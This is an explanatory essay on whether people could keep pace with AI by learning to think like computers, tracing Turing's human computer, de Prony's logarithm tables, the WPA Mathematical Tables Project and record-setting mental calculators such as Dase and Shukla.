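# Training people to think like computers in order to keep pace with AI

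## What it would mean to think like a computer

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental ability through training, drugs, devices or genetic methods. People have long wanted it to improve their school results or careers. Now that artificial intelligence (AI) has overtaken people at one mental task after another, some hope that trained or altered people could keep up with it. The methods range from mental arithmetic drills to brain implants and embryo selection. Some advocates want smarter people specifically so that they can make AI safe.

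The best-known fictional version of the idea is the mentat, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) and its sequels. Ten thousand years before the story begins, a revolt against "thinking machines" ended in a ban on computers, robots and AI. The ruling houses therefore employ mentats, people trained since youth to sift large amounts of data and draw conclusions from it, as computers once did. An addictive drug, sapho juice, strengthens their powers. In *Dune Messiah* (1969) Herbert calls one of them "a human computer".

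Mentats, however, never have to compete with machines, because of the ban. They only have to think better than untrained people. Later in Herbert's saga, the Spacing Guild's navigators do face competition from a machine. A drug has altered them so that they can steer ships between the stars, but they lose most of their importance once the engineers of the planet Ix build a device that can navigate. People today are closer to the navigators' position than to the mentats', because AI is not banned.

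### Turing's human computer

Herbert's phrase was much older than his novels. From the early 17th century until electronic calculators arrived, a "computer" was a person who computes, often a clerk in an office full of them. The British mathematician Alan Turing used this worker to explain the new electronic machines to readers of the philosophy journal *Mind*. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that the human computer follows fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The rules are in a book, which the employer changes for each new job. The worker has an unlimited supply of paper and may also use a desk calculator, though Turing thought the calculator unimportant. From here on, "human computer" means a person who calculates by following fixed rules exactly.

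Turing describes a digital computer as having three parts, each with a counterpart in the clerk's work. The *store* corresponds to the clerk's paper, including the working sheets and the rule book, and to any figures the clerk remembers. The *executive unit* performs the individual operations, which in some machines are as large as multiplying two ten-digit numbers and in others as small as writing down a 0. The *control* makes sure that the machine carries out the instructions correctly and in the right order, which the clerk does through discipline. Each instruction is a number in the store. In Turing's example, the digits 6809430217 mean "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302", where the final 17 specifies the operation. Other instructions make the machine repeat earlier steps until some condition holds, so a short table of instructions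 can produce a very long calculation.

Turing described programming a machine to do a clerk's job as asking the clerk how the job is done and translating the answer into a table of instructions. A clerk can also carry out any program by hand, given its table of instructions, enough paper and enough time. Turing added that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between clearly separate states. At this level, a person and a machine can in principle solve the same problems, and they differ in speed, accuracy and memory.

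In 1950, a person with enough paper could record about as much as a computer could store. Turing calculated that 100 sheets, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, would hold about three times as much as the computer then running in Manchester. The gap in speed was much larger. The Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the 19th century but never completed, would have been faster than a person calculating by hand. Turing estimated that it would still have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine, which he counted among the slower modern computers.

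The same sum for a present-day AI system shows that doing its work by hand would be wholly impractical. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one it performs roughly two arithmetical operations for every number it has stored. A small model might store one billion numbers; the leading models store far more. Written out at five digits each, one billion numbers would fill about 3.3 million of Turing's sheets. A clerk who needed 30 seconds for each operation, and never slept, would take about 1,900 years to produce a single word fragment, and at one slip in every thousand steps would make about two million errors.

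Turing remarked on the human side of this gap when he described the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He conceded that the game might seem unfair to the machine, because a man who pretended to be a machine would be "given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". In his sample dialogue, a player asked to add 34957 to 70764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A person can't imitate a machine's speed and accuracy the way a machine can imitate such delays and mistakes.

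### Three meanings of the phrase

"Thinking like a computer" can mean *following rules exactly*. Human computers did this as a job, and ordinary people can learn it, as whole offices of clerks did. It can also mean *calculating at machine speed*, which a person pretending to be a machine in Turing's test would have needed to do, and which a few gifted mental calculators nearly managed on certain problems. Or it can mean *adopting methods that machines discovered*. Players of the board game Go do this when they study a program's moves and use them in their own games, though they still think at a human pace.

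Being good at one of these is only weak evidence of being good at the others. A clerk who always follows the rules may be slow, and a Go player who learns a new opening from a program does not gain the program's ability to search thousands of positions.

Current AI systems are neural networks, so it is also a problem that people who talk of thinking like a computer usually have in mind a calculator or a program that somebody wrote line by line. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes a result to the next layer. The weights are adjustable numbers called parameters. They start out random, so at first the network's output is nonsense. Training consists of showing the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction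 that reduces the error. After an enormous number of these shifts, the network can translate a letter or write software, though no engineer wrote down the rules for doing so.

Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they worked by a method that was "largely experimental". That is a fair description of a neural network. Turing's own method of programming, asking the expert how a task is done and writing down the answer, does not apply to neural networks.

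A modern AI system runs on arithmetic, but its skill comes from the parameter values set during training. Someone who learned to multiply as fast as a calculator would have copied only the arithmetic. Pocket calculators have done this for decades but still cannot summarise a paragraph. Of the three meanings, only adopting machine-made methods draws on what the networks have learned, and it requires people to extract the method from the machine in a form they can use.

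### What would count as keeping pace

"Keeping pace" is ambiguous too. It can mean *matching AI's performance on a task*, such as an exam or a game, at a given moment. It can mean *matching AI's rate of improvement*, so that the gap does not reopen a year later. Or it can mean *staying able to understand and check AI's work*, even if one could not have produced it oneself.

Matching the machine's rate of improvement is by far the hardest goal. Suppose a machine's score on some test rises by *g* points a year, and a training course raises a person's score once, by *h* points. The course then delays the moment when the machine pulls ahead by *h*/*g* years. If the course adds 10 points and the machine gains 20 a year, the delay is six months. Only a method that kept producing gains at least as fast as the machine's would do more than delay that moment.

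*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a well-known statement of the pessimistic view. It opens with the answer "No" and compares augmented people to cyborg horses. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but someone who set out to build one a few years before the Model T would not have finished in time. On this view, augmented people would do no better against a superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at virtually every mental task. The analogy cannot show how fast either technology will move. It is also about competition, so it leaves open whether people could go on checking the machines' work. The same text supports human augmentation because smarter people might help to find a way out of the danger.

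The sense of keeping pace that matters most for safety is being able to check what AI systems do. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. *Control* means people's ability to oversee, correct and stop AI systems, whatever those systems' goals are. A system with the intended goals that nobody could switch off would be aligned but not under control, while one with harmful goals and reliable restraints would be under control but misaligned. In both cases, somebody has to judge whether what the system did was acceptable. Judging work can be easier than doing it, as when a referee follows a proof that he or she would never have found, but it becomes harder as the work gets longer and less familiar.

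Two ideas from psychology bear on how much such training could achieve. *Working memory* is the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds during a task. To multiply 47 by 86 mentally, one might work out 47 × 80 = 3,760, remember it while working out 47 × 6 = 282, and then add the two to get 4,042. Turing's clerk wrote the intermediate results down, but someone without paper has to hold them all in working memory. *Far transfer* is improvement on tasks unlike the one that was practised. Memorising strings of digits would produce far transfer if it made a person better at finding the flaw in a contract, and not just at remembering digits. Herbert's mentats can apply their training to almost any question, which would require a great deal of far transfer.

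### How quickly the machines improve

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, or standard test for AI, that illustrates the pace of progress. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1, though OpenAI's o3-mini reached 13.4% on the questions without images. Within two years Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code. Claude's scores come from the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of an online version of the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model.

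The rise is a little less steep than it looks. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first, and the organisers rejected any that the models got right, so the first scores were bound to be low. Tools account for only about eight points of the later result, and the rest came from the trained network alone. Test conditions also matter. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, got 53% in independent testing while refusing to answer 9% of the questions. None of this comes close to accounting for a rise from 8% to more than 50%.

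A person can no longer match AI's performance on Humanity's Last Exam, since nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects. The specialist who wrote a question can still check the answer to it. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam, they warned that a high score would show expert-level command of closed questions, which have one known answer, but would not by itself show an ability to do independent research.

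A second benchmark is closer to ordinary work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often evaluators judged the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, but that result is more than a year old and predates the current models.

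Newer models also fall short on some real work. The research institute Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). People can therefore still hope to match AI's performance on long or loosely defined work, but matching its rate of improvement is harder. Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) notes that its price to developers fell by a fifth at the same time. Customers had the improved model on the day of its release, whereas an improved training method has to be taught to each person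 from the start.

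## Offices of human computers

In some offices of human computers, a few mathematicians broke a large calculation into steps simple enough to carry out by rule, so the offices could hire clerks with hardly any training. Two well-known examples are Gaspard de Prony's office in Paris during the French Revolution and the Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938.

Both offices produced mathematical tables. Surveyors, navigators and engineers looked up logarithms and sines in books before pocket calculators existed. Logarithms were useful because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. To multiply two long numbers, someone could look up their logarithms, add them, and find the number whose logarithm was the sum.

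### De Prony's logarithm factory

The French metric reform of the 1790s divided the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. The government asked de Prony, an engineer who had become director of the national land survey in October 1791, for new tables that would surpass all earlier ones. According to Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, the calculations began in 1793 and finished in about mid-1796.

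De Prony knew that he would not live long enough to finish the job by the usual methods. He found the answer when he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour, as he told the French Academy of Sciences in an 1824 talk, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. Smith wrote that an untrained worker could hardly make one pin in a day, while ten workers splitting the job could make 48,000. De Prony decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

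He divided his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and worked out some basic constants. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and wrote the top row of each sheet. The clerks in the third group filled in the remaining rows by addition and subtraction. They had to know those two operations and write legibly, and almost none understood the theory behind the work.

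The size of the third group is uncertain. In 1824 de Prony put it at 70 or 80, and eight years later he gave a total of 150 to 200 computers. Roegel compared these figures with the office's salary lists and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. The astronomer Jérôme Lalande, who described the project in 1795, counted only 15, who produced 600 results a day. The lower numbers fit the amount of work. One clerk, Louis Saget, claimed to calculate 200 logarithms a day when he asked for a pay rise. Roegel assumes an average of 100 correct ones. At that rate, calculating 400,000 values twice each would take 8,000 working days, or 500 days for sixteen clerks. Roegel thinks that only two or three of the clerks may have been hairdressers whose aristocratic customers had disappeared, although a popular story describes the whole group that way.

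### The method of differences

The method of differences let the clerks produce logarithms by addition. In a table of *x*² + *x* + 41, for example, the first difference is how much the value grows from one row to the next, and the second difference is how much the first difference grows.

| *x* | *x*² + *x* + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
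| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | |
| 5 | 71 | | |

The second difference is always 2, because replacing *x* with *x* + 1 raises the value by 2*x* + 2, and that amount grows by 2 at each step. A clerk who has the starting row of 41, 2 and 2 can therefore build the whole table without squaring anything. Adding 2 to the last first difference, 10, gives 12, and adding 12 to 71 gives 83, the correct value for *x* = 6.

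Logarithms are harder, because none of their differences is exactly constant. Over a short stretch, however, one of the higher differences (the sixth, at most) changes so little that a clerk can treat it as constant. De Prony's second group therefore calculated a fresh starting row for every 200 numbers, which came to 950 starting rows between 10,000 and 200,000. The first difference of log *n*, for example, came from the formula

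Δ log *n* = *M* (1/*n* − 1/(2*n*²) + 1/(3*n*³) − …), where *M* ≈ 0.4343.

For *n* = 10,000 this gives about 0.0000434273. The terms shrink so fast that the group needed only a few of them. According to de Prony, the finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1% came from formulas and the rest from the clerks' additions and subtractions. Each clerk did 900 to 1,000 of these calculations a day.

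Small errors in the starting row grow as the clerk moves down the sheet. After 200 steps, an error in the first difference is multiplied by 200 in the result, and an error in the second difference by 19,900. The office therefore calculated the logarithms to 14 decimal places, the first differences to 16 and the second differences to 18. Roegel estimates that with these extra digits, the error at the end of a stretch would be at most about one unit in the 13th decimal place, if the clerks added correctly and rounding is ignored.

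### How the office caught mistakes

Errors were easier to find because they spread. A clerk who wrote 48 instead of 47 in the table above would get every later value wrong by one. At the end of a stretch of logarithms, the office could compare the clerk's last row with the next starting row, which the second group had calculated from the formulas. This one comparison could reveal a slip anywhere in the 200 rows above it.

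The clerks also did all the work twice, in two separate sets. If two clerks each make a mistake in one row out of 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will go wrong in the same row only once in 10,000 rows, and even then they will seldom write the same wrong number. When the two sheets disagreed, somebody had to redo the calculation.

The weak point of this system is that the two calculations may not be independent. Two clerks who start from the same faulty row and add correctly will get the same wrong answer. Both handwritten copies of the tables survive in Paris, and Roegel found that an error in one almost always appears in the other. He also quotes the 19th-century writer Dionysius Lardner, who reported that three or more of de Prony's computers, working separately, had sometimes returned the same wrong result. Edward Sang, a Scottish maker of tables, suspected that the clerks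 had copied from each other. Roegel did find one place where somebody seems to have concealed an error, but he doubts that copying was common, since Sang had never seen the manuscripts.

Nobody has worked out an error rate for the tables as a whole. Roegel checked 120 logarithms of numbers below 10,000, which the office gave to 19 decimal places. In one copy more than 20 are wrong, mostly in the last digit, and in the other copy nearly all are. The errors fall well past the 12 decimals that de Prony wanted to guarantee. The skilled second group, which calculated this section from formulas, probably made them. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the clerks with "the most limited intelligence", who worked by routine. He gave no figures, but one would expect this result if greater intelligence gave a clerk no advantage in the work.

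A checker can use the same differences to find a mistake in a finished table without knowing the formula. If a printer set 54 instead of 53 in the example above, the second differences would be 2, 3, 0, 3 instead of 2, 2, 2, 2.

De Prony's tables filled 17 large volumes, but France never printed them in full. The collapse of the revolutionary paper money ruined the printing contract, and an 1819 plan to share the cost with Britain also failed. An excerpt with eight decimal places appeared in 1891.

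### The Mathematical Tables Project

Most later computing offices did not follow de Prony's example. Grier (1998), in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, writes that before 1938 they usually employed well-educated assistants who could work independently. The New York project, part of the US agency that created work for the unemployed during the Great Depression, the Works Progress Administration, went back to unskilled labour because its purpose was to give people jobs. At its height it employed about 450 people.

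Arnold Lowan, who taught mathematics and physics at two New York colleges, ran the project. Its chief mathematician, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate but had been unable to find a post as a mathematician. Lowan noticed her when she took his evening course on relativity. According to *Prehistory*, a history of the project by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Blanch led a planning committee that devised the methods and turned them into worksheets. The committee thus did the work of de Prony's first two groups and, in Turing's terms, wrote programs for people.

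The worksheets divided the labour even more finely than de Prony had. Most of the clerks only added. A smaller number subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two people did division. According to Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), this was because some of the recruits did not understand negative numbers and most did not understand division. The planners therefore had them write positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red, so that they could handle negative numbers correctly without knowing what they were. A sign on the wall told them that black plus black made black and that red plus red made red. Anyone who had to combine black with red handed the sheet to Group 2, because adding numbers of opposite sign requires subtraction.

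The project had only a few adding machines, all second-hand, which its leaders used to calculate starting values and verify the clerks' results. Cross-checking was normal in such offices, and The Christian Science Monitor describes a supervising computer, called the comparator, who searched the work for discrepancies. NIST calls the project's results consistently high in quality but gives no error rate. Many scientists still looked down on the tables at first because they came from a relief programme.

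The project published 28 volumes of tables over ten years by Grier's count, or 37 by NIST's. During the Second World War it also calculated tables for the radio navigation system LORAN, studied how best to bomb a path through minefields, and did work for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The staff did the atomic calculations without knowing, or needing to know, what they were for.

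### How machines took over

Both offices succeeded because most of the work needed so little skill that they could hire almost anyone. Many clerks could also work at once, since one section of a table did not depend on the next, and a second clerk could check any sheet by repeating it. The arrangement also saved money because, as Babbage observed in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), dividing mental labour lets an employer buy exactly the skill that each step requires. In de Prony's office around the beginning of 1796, a calculator earned 3,750 francs a year and a section chief 7,500.

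All this made the clerks easy to replace, because an engineer who mechanises a job must first know exactly what the worker does at every step, and the planners had already written that down. Babbage cited de Prony's organisation in 1822, when he proposed a "difference engine" that would do the third group's work. It did not need a separate way to subtract. On a machine with ten digits, subtracting 17 gives the same result as adding 9,999,999,983, because the machine drops the extra 1 that the addition produces at the left. The New York office used black and red pencils to deal with the same problem more than a century later.

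Babbage completed neither the difference engine nor his more ambitious Analytical Engine, so people kept doing the calculations until electronic machines arrived. Turing said the Manchester machine was about 100 times faster than the Analytical Engine, which would itself have been faster than a human computer. If he was right, five Manchester machines would have done more work than all 450 clerks in New York together. An office could double its output by doubling its clerks, but the new ones would be no faster than the old. Hiring might have let it match the machines' performance for a while, but not their rate of improvement.

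People could still check the machines' work for a while longer, since anyone who can subtract can test a table by its differences. But checking also follows fixed rules, and Roegel notes that the first electronic computers soon took it over.

Machines replaced human computers gradually. The Works Progress Administration stopped supporting the New York project in early 1943, and the office shrank, though military work kept it going. After the war, NIST writes, human computers were "beginning to lose the edge to automatic computers". The New York office closed in 1948. IBM began to sell its 701 electronic computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all large calculations, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

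The clerks' job declined, but people who had planned the work continued in computing. About 25 members of the New York group moved to a new computation laboratory at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington, while Blanch went to Los Angeles to lead the computing office of the bureau's institute there. *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America, traces the groups that built two early electronic computers, SEAC and SWAC, back to the project. Some human computers elsewhere became programmers. The University of Pennsylvania chose six women from its computing staff to set up problems on ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, and they now had to work out the machine's instructions themselves.

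## Mental calculators and the limits of calculation in the head

The clerks in de Prony's and Lowan's offices were mostly people of ordinary ability who worked on paper. A few people can calculate far faster, entirely in their heads. They come closer to machine speed than anyone else, and their times give some idea of how fast a human brain can do arithmetic.

### Dase's multiplications

The German mental calculator Zacharias Dase (1824–1861) began giving exhibitions at 15 and toured Germany, Austria and England. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Johann Martin Zacharias Dase*, a member of the audience would set a problem, and Dase would write the numbers on a blackboard, work out the answer in his head, write it down and then check it. He could hold a conversation at the same time.

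In *Arithmetical Prodigies* (1891), the psychologist Scripture collected reports of Dase's calculation times. The astronomer Heinrich Christian Schumacher reported the shortest, 54 seconds, after asking Dase to multiply 79,532,853 by 93,758,479. Dase also multiplied numbers of 20, 40 and 100 digits.

One way to compare these times is to count the steps in the method taught at school, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. 47 × 86 requires four products: 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 4 × 8. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers requires *n*² products.

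| Digits in each number | Dase's time | Single-digit products | Products per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54 seconds | 64 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 400 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 40 minutes | 1,600 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 8 hours 45 minutes | 10,000 | 0.3 |

Dase never explained his method well, so the last column is only a guide. He may have memorized many two-digit products and worked with pairs of digits, which would have cut the number of steps to a quarter. That reduction would have applied at every length, so his rate at 100 digits would still have been about a quarter of his rate at 8 digits.

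Memory is the most likely reason for the fall. Multiplying 7 by 8 is no harder in a long calculation than in a short one, but the person calculating has to add the result in the right place to a running total held in memory. That total grows to about 16 digits for two 8-digit numbers and about 200 digits for two 100-digit numbers. Tiredness may also have slowed Dase, although he said calculating never tired him.

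The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought that a skilled calculator with pencil and paper could have done the 100-digit multiplication in about half the time, or at roughly 0.6 products per second. If that pace holds for numbers of any length, Dase was about twice as fast as someone working on paper at 8 digits, about as fast at 40, and half as fast at 100. Writing everything down takes time, but it means the calculator doesn't have to remember the digits.

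Dase was not always reliable. In Hamburg in 1840 he sometimes made large mistakes, and in an 1845 test in front of Schumacher he got every answer wrong, apparently because of a headache. Nobody timed him under modern competition rules.

### Modern records

Today's mental calculators compete on random problems against a stopwatch. The online list *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* includes times for adding 100 single digits. The earliest, from 1977, is 32.57 seconds. The Spanish calculator Alberto Coto took 19.23 seconds in 1999, or about five digits a second. In 2019 another Spaniard, Ramon Abella Villa, averaged 14.71 seconds over three correct attempts, so the speed has a little more than doubled in 42 years.

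The multiplication record has improved faster. Competitors must multiply ten pairs of 8-digit numbers in a row without an error. In 2006 the best time was 13 minutes, or 78 seconds per pair, which was slower than Dase's one timed attempt. According to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*, Aaryan Shukla of India, then 14, took 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in December 2024. The online list gives a time ten seconds shorter for the same day. By the Guinness figure, he averaged 15.5 seconds per pair and about 4.1 single-digit products a second, three and a half times Dase's rate.

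Some of that advantage comes from a method that needs less memory. Most competitors use a form of *criss-cross multiplication*, which finishes one digit of the answer at a time. For 47 × 86:

- The last digit comes from 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- The next comes from 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, plus the 4 carried, which makes 84. Write 4 and carry 8.
- The rest comes from 4 × 8 = 32, plus the 8 carried, which makes 40. The answer is 4,042.

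A competitor has to remember only the current sum and the carry, because the rules let the two numbers stay on the screen and allow the digits of the answer to be written down in any order. By Scripture's description, Dase worked out the whole product in his head before he wrote it down, so his task was harder than Shukla's.

Speed also reduces accuracy. World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024) reports that Shukla won the competition, held in Germany with 35 calculators from 16 countries. In ten minutes he multiplied 28 pairs of 8-digit numbers correctly, seven more than the runner-up. He also lost three points, one for each wrong answer, so about one in ten of his answers was wrong. To find the errors, an office of human computers would have needed a second person to repeat every multiplication.

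Shukla was still improving in 2026. *Aaryan Shukla created two new World Records*, a forum post about a championship in Italy that April, reports that he did ten divisions of a 10-digit number by a 5-digit number in 28.81 seconds and found the square roots of ten 8-digit numbers in 71.22 seconds. The first division record on the online list, from 2011, was 6 minutes 7 seconds, so the record time fell by a factor of nearly thirteen in 15 years, though the first records in a new event are usually easy to beat.

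### Roots and shortcuts

Some of the most impressive feats need much less calculation than they seem to. In 1837 Vito Mangiamele, a Sicilian shepherd's son aged about ten, appeared before the French Academy of Sciences and worked out in about half a minute that the cube root of 3,796,416 is 156. His masters kept his methods secret, but anyone who knows a few cubes can find this root. The part of the number before the last comma, 3,796, lies between 15³ = 3,375 and 16³ = 4,096, so the root begins with 15. Only numbers ending in 6 have cubes that end in 6, so the last digit must be 6.

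The same kind of reasoning works for 13th roots, the speciality of the French calculator Alexis Lemaire. The 13th root of 8,192 is 2, because thirteen 2s multiplied together make 8,192. If a number has 100 digits and its 13th root is a whole number, that root must lie between 41,246,264 and 49,238,826, so its first digit is always 4. Its last digit always matches that of the 100-digit number, because the last digits of successive powers repeat every four steps. The powers of 7, for example, end in 7, 9, 3, 1 and then 7 again, so the 13th power also ends in 7.

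If the root ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, the last three digits of the 100-digit number determine the last three digits of the root. The first five digits of the 100-digit number narrow the root down to at most about 320 consecutive whole numbers, only one of which can have the right three-digit ending. A mental calculator who has memorised the right tables and can use them quickly therefore needs only eight of the 100 digits to find the root.

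This explains how the times could fall nearly 400-fold without anyone's brain becoming that much faster at arithmetic. The first record for a 100-digit number, set in 1970, was 23 minutes. Lemaire's official record in 2002 was 13.55 seconds, and in an unofficial attempt in December 2004 he took 3.625 seconds, including reading the number and giving the root. He then moved on to 200-digit numbers, whose 13th roots have 16 digits and about 394 trillion possible values. He needed 742 attempts to set his first record for these, at more than eight and a half minutes, and by the end of 2007 he had reduced it to 70.2 seconds.

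### How they do it

Mental calculators save work by remembering facts that other people would have to calculate. Jedediah Buxton, an 18th-century English labourer who could not write his own name, knew how many minutes are in a year and how many hair's-breadths are in a mile. Gauss knew the first decimals of all the logarithms in the tables and used them to make quick estimates.

They also practise procedures until they hardly need to think about them. The English engineer George Bidder (1806–1878) left the clearest description of how this starts. As a boy he laid out lead shot in squares and counted it to satisfy himself that 8 × 8 is 64. He learned the multiplication table this way up to 10 × 10 and no further. To find 13 × 17, he added 10 × 10, 10 × 7, 3 × 10 and 3 × 7 to get 221. He then worked up to longer numbers one digit at a time. He once multiplied two 12-digit numbers, but called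 it "a great and distressing effort".

Shukla, by contrast, can't describe what he does. In Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025), he says it happens too fast for him to think about. That is typical of a highly practised skill. Some other champions learned on an abacus and now calculate by imagining its beads moving.

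Practised procedures work best on familiar problems. The organisers of the 2024 World Cup set some tasks that they announced only during the competition. One was to multiply two pairs of 5-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each problem needed only 50 single-digit products, compared with 64 in the ordinary event, where competitors multiply two 8-digit numbers. Even so, the best score after ten minutes was two correct answers. Two competitors reached that score, but Shukla, who had managed 28 in the ordinary event, did not. He did get all 30 answers right in a different surprise task, which mixed short multiplications with additions and subtractions. His skill therefore carries over to other arithmetic to some extent, but it can be far less useful when the same steps are arranged in an unfamiliar way.

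Mental calculators can also get round the limits of working memory by using long-term memory. The German calculator Rüdiger Gamm memorises large powers. At the 2008 World Cup he recited 81 to the power of 100, which has 191 digits, in about two and a half minutes. In a study published in 2001, the psychologist Mauro Pesenti and colleagues scanned Gamm's brain while he calculated. They found that he used parts of the right frontal lobe and the inner temporal lobe that help to store and recall long-term memories, and that people without his training did not use these areas for the same kind of work. They concluded that Gamm could store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly, instead of making the effort to keep them all in mind.

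This would help explain how anyone could keep track of a running total as long as Dase's. But Pesenti and colleagues studied only one expert, and scanning an adult who has trained for years can't show whether he was born with an unusual brain or acquired it.

### Talent or practice

Evidence supports both explanations. Shukla started at six and practises for five or six hours a day. The multiplication record became five times faster between 2006 and 2024, which is too short a time for people's genes to change, so better methods, harder training and more competitors must account for the improvement. Dase partly credited his skill to playing dominoes as a child.

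On the other hand, some people seem to have had the ability before they had much chance to practise. Gauss used to say that he corrected a mistake in his father's wage calculations when he was three. Richard Whately, later Archbishop of Dublin, remembered that his gift for calculation appeared when he was between five and six and lasted about three years. Gamm was the worst in his class at mathematics, but he noticed that he could answer problems on the radio faster than a champion. He then began to train, in his early twenties, and won a television contest a year later. Allan Snyder, an expert on people with exceptional isolated abilities, examined him and attributed his skill to genetics. Shukla's father calls his son "a one in a billion kind of person", from a family with no other mental calculators.

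Most of this evidence can't separate talent from practice, because a child who finds numbers easy is also more likely to spend hours on them. Childhood stories told by famous men are also weak evidence. The rising records show that training can make the best calculators much faster, but not that an average person with the same training would come close to them. To test that, researchers would have to train people who didn't choose to be trained, as they have done with the mental abacus.

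### Fast calculation and mathematical ability

Scripture divided the prodigies into the one-sided, such as Buxton and Dase, whose only talent was calculation, and the many-sided, who calculated as part of a wider gift. Gauss, the greatest mathematician of his century, is the clearest example of the many-sided group.

Buxton's interests hardly went beyond counting. When his hosts in London took him to see *Richard III*, he counted the dancers' steps and the words that the actor David Garrick spoke. Dase had little ability outside calculation. A man named Petersen tried for six weeks to teach him the first elements of mathematics, without success, and nobody in England could get him to understand a proposition in Euclid.

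Dase still did useful scientific work when a mathematician told him what to calculate. In Vienna he attended lectures by L. K. Schulz von Strassnitsky, who suggested that he work out π. He used the formula

π/4 = arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/5) + arctan(1/8), where arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − …

The formula reduces the problem to a long series of divisions, additions and subtractions. For 200 decimal places, the first arctangent alone needs more than 300 terms. Dase finished in about two months and got all 200 places right, a record at the time. He also calculated the natural logarithms of the numbers up to 1,005,000. With Gauss's support, he then began a table of the factors of all numbers in the seventh to tenth millions, and had nearly finished the eighth million when he died. His skill was fast arithmetic, the kind of work de Prony gave to his third group of clerks.

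Bidder belongs somewhere between Dase and Gauss. His father showed him off around the country as a child, but he later went to university in Edinburgh, won a mathematics prize there and became one of Britain's leading engineers. Two days before his death, a friend wondered how many waves of red light strike the eye in a second, if light travels 190,000 miles a second and there are 36,918 waves to an inch. Before the friend could start writing, Bidder answered 444,433,651,200,000, which is correct for those figures. He had to know that a mile has 63,360 inches and recognize that the problem was a multiplication of three numbers. Recognizing that is easy for an engineer but might not have been for Dase.

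According to an article in The New York Review of Books, fast mental calculation seems to have little correlation with creative mathematical ability. The article lists Gauss, John Wallis, Leonhard Euler and John von Neumann as mathematicians who had both, but says that most first-rate mathematicians are no better at mental arithmetic than a good accountant. These examples may mislead, because a poor man with no other talent had a strong reason to calculate on stage, while biographers of a great mathematician have more interesting things to write about than his arithmetic. Even so, Dase and Buxton show that very fast calculation does not guarantee mathematical understanding.

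### People against processors

Shukla can add numbers faster than a person can type them into a calculator. He added 50 five-digit numbers in 18.71 seconds, and typing them in that time would require about 16 keystrokes a second. He has this advantage only because typing is slow, so he loses it when a computer already has the numbers in memory.

An ordinary desktop processor runs at about three billion cycles a second, and each core can start a new multiplication of two 8-digit numbers every cycle. In one second, one core can do as many of these multiplications as Shukla could do in nearly 1,500 years of working nonstop at his record pace. If the human record kept improving fivefold every 19 years, it would take almost three centuries to reach the core's speed.

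The record can't keep improving for that long, because competitors also have to give their answers. The ten products in Shukla's record contain about 160 digits, so he was entering about one digit a second on average. Even someone who knew all the answers in advance would need a good part of Shukla's time to write them down. This limit comes up again with brain implants. In arithmetic, people can't match the computer's performance or its rate of improvement.

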